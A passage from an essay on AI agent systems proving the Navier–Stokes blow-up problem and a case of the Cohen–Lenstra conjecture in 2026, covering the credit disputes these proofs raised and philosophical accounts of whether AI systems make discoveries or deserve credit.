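where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f any outside force. A solution "blows up" if the speed somewhere grows without limit within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether this can happen to a fluid that starts out moving smoothly. Its official wording has four versions, and a proof of any one of them settles the problem. Versions A and B state that the motion always stays smooth if there is no outside force. Versions C and D state that it can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force.

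For any flow u, one can rearrange the equation to find the force that would produce it:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p − ν∇²u

The main difficulty in proving C is to find a flow that blows up while this force stays smooth. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had spent several years developing a way to do this. They add up infinitely many layers of flow, each well behaved on its own. The mathematician Terence Tao explains on Mastodon (Tao (2026)) that each new layer is small and varies rapidly in space, and that the smoother flow already there amplifies the new layer exponentially until it dominates. The sum of the layers blows up, but although each layer comes with a smooth force, infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had proved blow-up for a version of the simpler Euler equations, which describe a fluid without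 viscosity, but only with a rough force.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made the force smooth in the Euler case with the help of several language models. They had a proof in Lean by 22 August 2026. Buckmaster called the first version that a model wrote "the most horrendous I have ever read".

On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Clay problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how they set groups of agents, running on an unreleased model, to work on every Clay problem still open and a few other problems. Some groups tried to prove A and B, and others C and D. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents proved that the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem,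 so they moved agents to it from the other Clay problems and gave them the Euler proof. They also used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. After 88 hours, a group of about 10,000 agents had proved C and D. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean.

The flow in OpenAI's proof is a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks. The terms on the right of the rearranged equation become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

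Buckmaster and Alpöge released their results late on 7 September, about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement and sooner than they had planned, because word of their progress had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster suspects that this news led OpenAI to the version with a force. OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before the pair released it, and that the two proofs differ significantly. It acknowledges the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force, and says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI would not say whether the model was trained on user data, which might have included the pair's private prompts.

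The dispute about the data concerns what OpenAI owed to Buckmaster and Alpöge. The debt to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa is much clearer. According to Quanta Magazine, both groups relied heavily on the pair's work, and Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, considers them the heroes of the story. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), by an anonymous Belgian researcher, objects that OpenAI's paper lists "OPENAI" as its only author. Readers therefore can't tell from the title page who supplied the strategy or what the agents contributed.

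Scientific American also raised a mathematical complaint. OpenAI had solved the problem as written, but many experts had imagined it without an outside force. Alpöge and Buckmaster solved that version in November, again with heavy use of AI. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes their strategy as one experts had expected. Alpöge and Buckmaster computed an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Their result also answers C, since a force of zero is smooth. OpenAI's proof had left A and B open.

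### A case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

Every whole number factors into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. If one adds √−5 to the whole numbers, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down further. An imaginary quadratic field is a number system made by adding the square root of a negative number to the fractions. Its class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails there.

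In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made a series of predictions about class groups. One was that the class group of an imaginary quadratic field has, on average, exactly 2 elements x that satisfy 5x = 0, where 5x means x combined with itself five times. Mathematicians had proved the corresponding statement for 3 in 1971, but for 5 they could not even show that the average was finite. Their best bound grew roughly as the fourth root of the size of the fields, which allowed an average of around 1,000 for fields up to size 10¹².

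In December 2026 Google DeepMind published a proof that the average is 2. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) describes how Cogentic, a team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, found the proof. The agents first reduced the bound to a power of a logarithm, then showed that the average is finite. After the researchers pressed for the exact value, the agents proved that the average is greater than 1, and then that it is 2.

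Their central idea was to give 2x a name of its own, y, and use two short relations:

2x = y and 2y = −x

The relations x + x − y = 0 and y + y + x = 0 give y = 2x and 2y = −x, so 4x = −x and therefore 5x = 0. Each relation has only three terms, which links the problem for 5 to methods that mathematicians already had for 3. Counting the solutions was still hard, so the agents used homogeneous dynamics, the study of flows on spaces of lattices, which rarely appears in this area of number theory (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*).

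Their human collaborator was Carlo Pagano, a number theorist at Concordia University and Google DeepMind who had been Lenstra's doctoral student. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that the system worked under Pagano's guidance. But 新智元, citing the paper's section on collaboration, adds that Pagano worked out the main idea of the proof only after the agents had finished it. He then turned the idea into a general method for every odd prime and gave it to the agents, who used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem and to show that a positive proportion of quadratic fields have a class number (the size of the class group) divisible by 3. Pagano certainly guided this later work, but his guidance on the original proof seems to have consisted mainly of asking the agents for more.

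### Who did what

| | Navier–Stokes with a force | Navier–Stokes without a force | Cohen–Lenstra for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem | OpenAI's researchers, from the Clay list | Alpöge and Buckmaster | People at Google DeepMind, from a 1984 conjecture |
| Who supplied the method | The agents, building on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, while researchers passed ideas between groups | Alpöge, Buckmaster and their AI models, by a route that experts expected | The agents, building on work about the case of 3 |
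| Who judged the result | Lean, then mathematicians, some of whom had wanted a different version | Lean and mathematicians | AI reviewers, Lean and Pagano |

VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) argues that people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and have to interpret the results. People did set the agenda in all three cases. The claim about strategies is less convincing for Cohen–Lenstra, where the decisive idea came from the agents. Cogentic had even less help with six other mathematical papers in November, which involved no human input beyond the initial prompt, according to Faisal's *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (2026).

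These cases are part of a much larger surge in solved problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The ranking measures attention more than difficulty, but mathematicians have usually made many failed attempts at a widely discussed problem.

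According to the same post, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI's successes are not unusually tilted towards them. A system might find a counterexample by trying a huge number of candidates, with little idea of why the successful one works, but a counterexample can also require a great deal of insight. OpenAI's vortex is a counterexample to the idea that a smoothly forced fluid must stay smooth, and the agents needed a long argument to show that it behaves as they said.

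### Competence and self-reflection

In *Can AI Make Scientific Discoveries?* (2025), the philosopher Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini argues that current AI systems do not make discoveries by themselves.

1. A discovery is an achievement in gaining knowledge, which is more than coming across something important.
2. A find is such an achievement only if it expresses the finder's competence in the field.
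3. The finder must also have some insight into that competence, including its limits.
4. Current AI systems lack the necessary competence and self-reflection.
5. They therefore do not make independent discoveries.

Bergamaschi Ganapini gives the example of a Roman child who fell through a hole into Nero's buried palace. The child found the palace but did not discover it in the scientific sense. Similarly, the farmers who struck the Terracotta Army while digging a well in 1974 knew nothing of its importance. By contrast, the palaeontologists who found Tiktaalik, a fossil intermediate between fish and land animals, had worked out what to look for and which rocks might contain it.

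The main argument against AI competence is that nobody can see how a neural network reaches its answer, so it may have relied on accidental features instead of the ones that matter. This is a serious worry in empirical research, where agents often make weak use of their evidence. But in a proof, every step that justifies the result is on the page. The relation 2y = −x plays the same role in the argument regardless of how the agents arrived at it.

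Someone could still say that 10,000 agents just got lucky. If each agent had one chance in 10,000 and they all worked independently, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

Even one chance in 10,000 of proving a hard theorem would require considerable mathematical ability, because random text would practically never be a valid proof. Success across many attempts is therefore unlike a lottery, where enough tickets usually produce a winner without any skill. The agents also exchanged 2.7 million messages and built on one another's work, so it makes more sense to ask whether the whole group was competent. Its proofs of both the Euler and the Navier–Stokes results suggest that it was.

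Self-reflection is harder to establish. In Cogentic, one set of reviewing agents criticises each draft and another compares drafts to look for shared errors. All of them treat every step as wrong until someone proves it. A permanent record holds the intermediate results that survive, along with failed approaches. The system therefore has a good procedure for dealing with its own mistakes, but its designers wrote that procedure, and being able to catch mistakes is not the same as having insight into what one is good at. One could test for such insight by asking the system to predict, before it starts, which problems it will solve and how. If its predictions were accurate even for unfamiliar kinds of problem, step 4 would be difficult to defend.

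### Discovery as closing a gap

In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman (2025) reject steps 2 and 3. They use the term "cognitivism" for the view that discovery depends on mental capacities, and they count the demand for broad knowledge of a field as part of that view. Their main counterexample is Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who noticed the first pulsar in 1967.

1. Bell Burnell was a second-year doctoral student who saw an odd, regularly repeating mark on the chart from a radio telescope. She could not explain it or say whether it conflicted with any theory.
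2. She lacked the deep competence, insight and knowledge of the field that cognitivists require.
3. She nevertheless discovered the pulsar, and many people thought it unjust that she did not share the Nobel Prize for it.
4. Discovery therefore does not require those capacities.
5. What it requires is success with a gap in knowledge, either by revealing one that nobody knew about or by closing one that people had already identified.
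6. AI systems can do this, so they can make discoveries.

Duede and Friedman support step 6 with the bin-packing problem, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must be packed into as few bins as possible. A standard rule puts each item into the bin where it leaves the least space. If an item of size 3 could go into a bin with 4 units free or one with 7, this rule puts it in the first and leaves 1 unit, which may be too little for any later item. Researchers had a language model write new rules, tested each one automatically and gave the best ones back to the model to improve, about a million times. The system found a rule that packs tightly but avoids leaving gaps too small to use. Mathematicians had expected a better rule to exist but did not know of one. The system found it with, in Duede and Friedman's view, no awareness of its own abilities and no general understanding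 of mathematics.

Bell Burnell's case is a weaker counterexample than its proponents want. She could not have explained a pulsar, but she knew what the chart normally looked like and recognised that this mark was different. That is a practical and fairly narrow competence. A cognitivist could lower the standard enough to include her and still hold that discovery takes skill.

Duede and Friedman also have to explain why the farmers did not discover the Terracotta Army. They answer that the farmers exposed it by accident, whereas Bell Burnell succeeded in revealing a gap because she followed up what she saw and collected more data. This is sensible, but it brings back a condition on the discoverer. If the difference between success and accident is that one person was inquiring and the other was digging a well, then discovery seems to require inquiry, though not expertise. That is close to Beisbart's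 condition that an experimenter must aim to learn something. The bin-packing program is an awkward example for them, because the researchers who built it were more clearly inquiring than the program was.

Duede and Friedman face a similar problem with calculators, which produce new results all the time. They say that a calculator only speeds up work that people could in principle do themselves, while the bin-packing system worked out how to reach something people could not have reached alone. But people could in principle have written and tested a million rules too. It might be better to distinguish calculators by the fact that somebody has to tell them which steps to take. By that standard, Cogentic is very unlike a calculator, since nobody told it to introduce y or to use homogeneous dynamics.

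On Duede and Friedman's account, OpenAI's agents discovered that a smoothly forced fluid can blow up, and Cogentic discovered that the average for 5 is 2. In each case people had described the gap precisely and the system closed it. The account is less clear about whether the gap that matters is not knowing whether a statement is true or not knowing why it is true. In November, Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was enormous and existed only in Lean code. Mathematicians learned from it that the statement is true, but Tao expected them to need some time to extract the strategy. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) reproduces an earlier warning from Tao that a company could technically solve a problem in this way while adding almost nothing to mathematics.

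This suggests a way to divide credit in the Cohen–Lenstra case. The agents showed that the theorem was true and supplied the idea behind the proof. Pagano recognised that the idea would work for other primes. If understanding is part of what mathematicians want from a discovery, Pagano contributed to the discovery even though the agents had already proved the theorem.

Duede and Friedman add that making a discovery does not make an AI a scientist, and that they are not proposing it for prizes. They also consider the objection that a discoverer needs standing in the scientific community, such as the right to present a finding and have others take it seriously. They admit that existing AI systems usually lack this, but reply that standing depends on changeable customs, and that an outsider whom everyone ignored could still have discovered something. This is a good reason not to require standing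 for having found a result, but it is less convincing if standing includes answering questions about the result, because that is how other people come to understand and trust it. Tao was glad that the Riemann proof at least had a human author whom mathematicians could ask.

### Discoveries without a single discoverer

Bergamaschi Ganapini asks whether an AI system qualifies as a discoverer, and Duede and Friedman mostly answer in the same terms. Other philosophers doubt that a discovery needs a single discoverer. They criticise what they call the agent-centred view, which holds that one person or small team did the important part of the work and succeeded because of their special abilities.

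1. In many discoveries, different people did different essential parts. Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, but others had seen this before, and it was Howard Florey and Ernst Chain, with many colleagues, who turned penicillin into a usable drug.
2. AI makes this more obvious. If we name only the system as the discoverer, we leave out the people who posed the problem and built the system. If we name only the people, we treat the system like a microscope even when it supplied the central idea.
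3. Calling them joint discoverers on equal terms is no better, because their contributions differ in kind and importance.
4. The discovery therefore belongs in the first place to the whole collective, and its members deserve credit according to what each contributed.

On this collective-centred view, a contribution counts for more if it made a large difference, was hard to replace, took a lot of work, bore directly on the result, or was original. Leading the project and working independently also count. None of these is necessary, so an AI system could deserve a lot of credit for originality and very little for leadership.

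The view suits the Navier–Stokes proof especially well because no single agent was obviously the discoverer. Thousands of agents worked at once, and the researchers carried ideas between groups and switched the agents to a newer version of the model partway through. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa score highly for originality, although they had no part in the final run. OpenAI's researchers provided leadership and computing power. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the computing power cost millions of dollars. The agents contributed most directly, since they produced the proof.

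It is harder to judge how replaceable each contribution was. Alpöge and Buckmaster proved a stronger result eleven weeks after OpenAI's agents finished, but this doesn't show that the agents brought the answer forward by only eleven weeks. OpenAI's success may have encouraged Alpöge and Buckmaster or changed what they worked on, and they also depended heavily on AI. In any case, a replaceable contribution can still deserve credit, because two people who independently make the same discovery have both made it.

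A common objection to the collective-centred view is that it sets no clear limit on who shares the credit. The Clay Institute posed the problem, and the makers of the chips were essential too. Defenders of the view accept that the boundary is vague and that people will argue over the shares, and they are probably right that the same is true of most discoveries. A more important limitation is that dividing the credit doesn't settle what kind of thing each contributor is. Lean was essential to all three proofs, but nobody concludes from this that Lean is an agent. Duede and Friedman allow that the discoverer may sometimes be a collective, so their account can be combined with this one. Cognitivists can also adopt the collective-centred view by requiring that somebody in the collective understands what it has found. Pagano would meet that requirement for Cohen–Lenstra, but only after the agents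 had completed the proof.

### Credit, agency and responsibility

People often move from crediting an AI system with a discovery to calling it an agent, and then to asking whether it should be held responsible for what it does. Some of these steps are justified only under particular accounts of these concepts, and others aren't justified under any of them.

Whether discovery implies agency depends on the account of discovery. For a cognitivist, a discoverer must be competent and able to reflect on that competence, which is close to what Dung requires for acting for reasons. An AI discovery in this sense would be excellent evidence of agency, but a cognitivist would want to establish the competence and reflection first, so the theorem alone isn't enough. Duede and Friedman require neither, and they also credit the bin-packing program with a discovery, so a discovery in their sense is little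 evidence of agency. Someone who argues that Cogentic must be an agent because it solved a problem that people had failed to solve for 42 years is combining the cognitivist's demanding idea of discovery with the gap account's easy test for it.

How the system reached the theorem can still be evidence of agency. Cogentic moved from a weak bound to a stronger one and then to the exact value, which looks like the pursuit of a goal over many steps. That would be evidence even if the last step had failed and there were no discovery to credit. An agent also need not discover anything. The farmers at the Terracotta Army were agents, and so were the mathematicians who worked on Navier–Stokes without solving it.

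Credit does not imply responsibility either. Ignaz Semmelweis, who found in the 1840s that handwashing prevented deaths from childbed fever, still deserves credit, but he is dead and can no longer answer for anything. Conversely, a company can be responsible for a result that none of its staff worked out. Google chose to publish Cogentic's paper on factoring whole numbers, and some widely used encryption relies on the difficulty of that problem. Faisal does not consider the result a practical threat. But if publishing such a paper did harm someone, Google would be responsible for releasing it, however little its employees had contributed to the mathematics.

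Whether agency implies responsibility depends partly on how agency is defined. Tollon holds that calling something an agent already says something about its responsibility, which makes the inference nearly automatic. The inference fails on Dung's profile of agency, where even a bacterium has some agency. A system could therefore score well on that profile while its developers remain fully responsible.

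On every account, if a system supplied the central idea of a proof, the people who ran it should not claim that idea as their own, whether or not the system deserves any credit itself. Similarly, a student who hands in an essay that a program wrote has taken too much credit, whether or not the program is an author. For the same reason, OpenAI can't settle the matter by naming itself as the only author. That credits the company with whatever the agents contributed, and doesn't distinguish their contribution from that of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

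A prize is a reward as well as a record of who did what, so awarding one also means deciding who should get the money. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the Clay prize. The Clay Institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules predate this use of AI, and the institute has not decided who should receive the money for the Riemann hypothesis, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*. It could pay Alpöge, share the money more widely or keep it, without first deciding whether the AI model made a discovery or is an agent. To divide the credit for Navier–Stokes fairly, mathematicians would need to see the run. The agents' 2.7 million messages could help show which ideas came from published papers, which came from OpenAI's researchers, and which first appeared in the messages.
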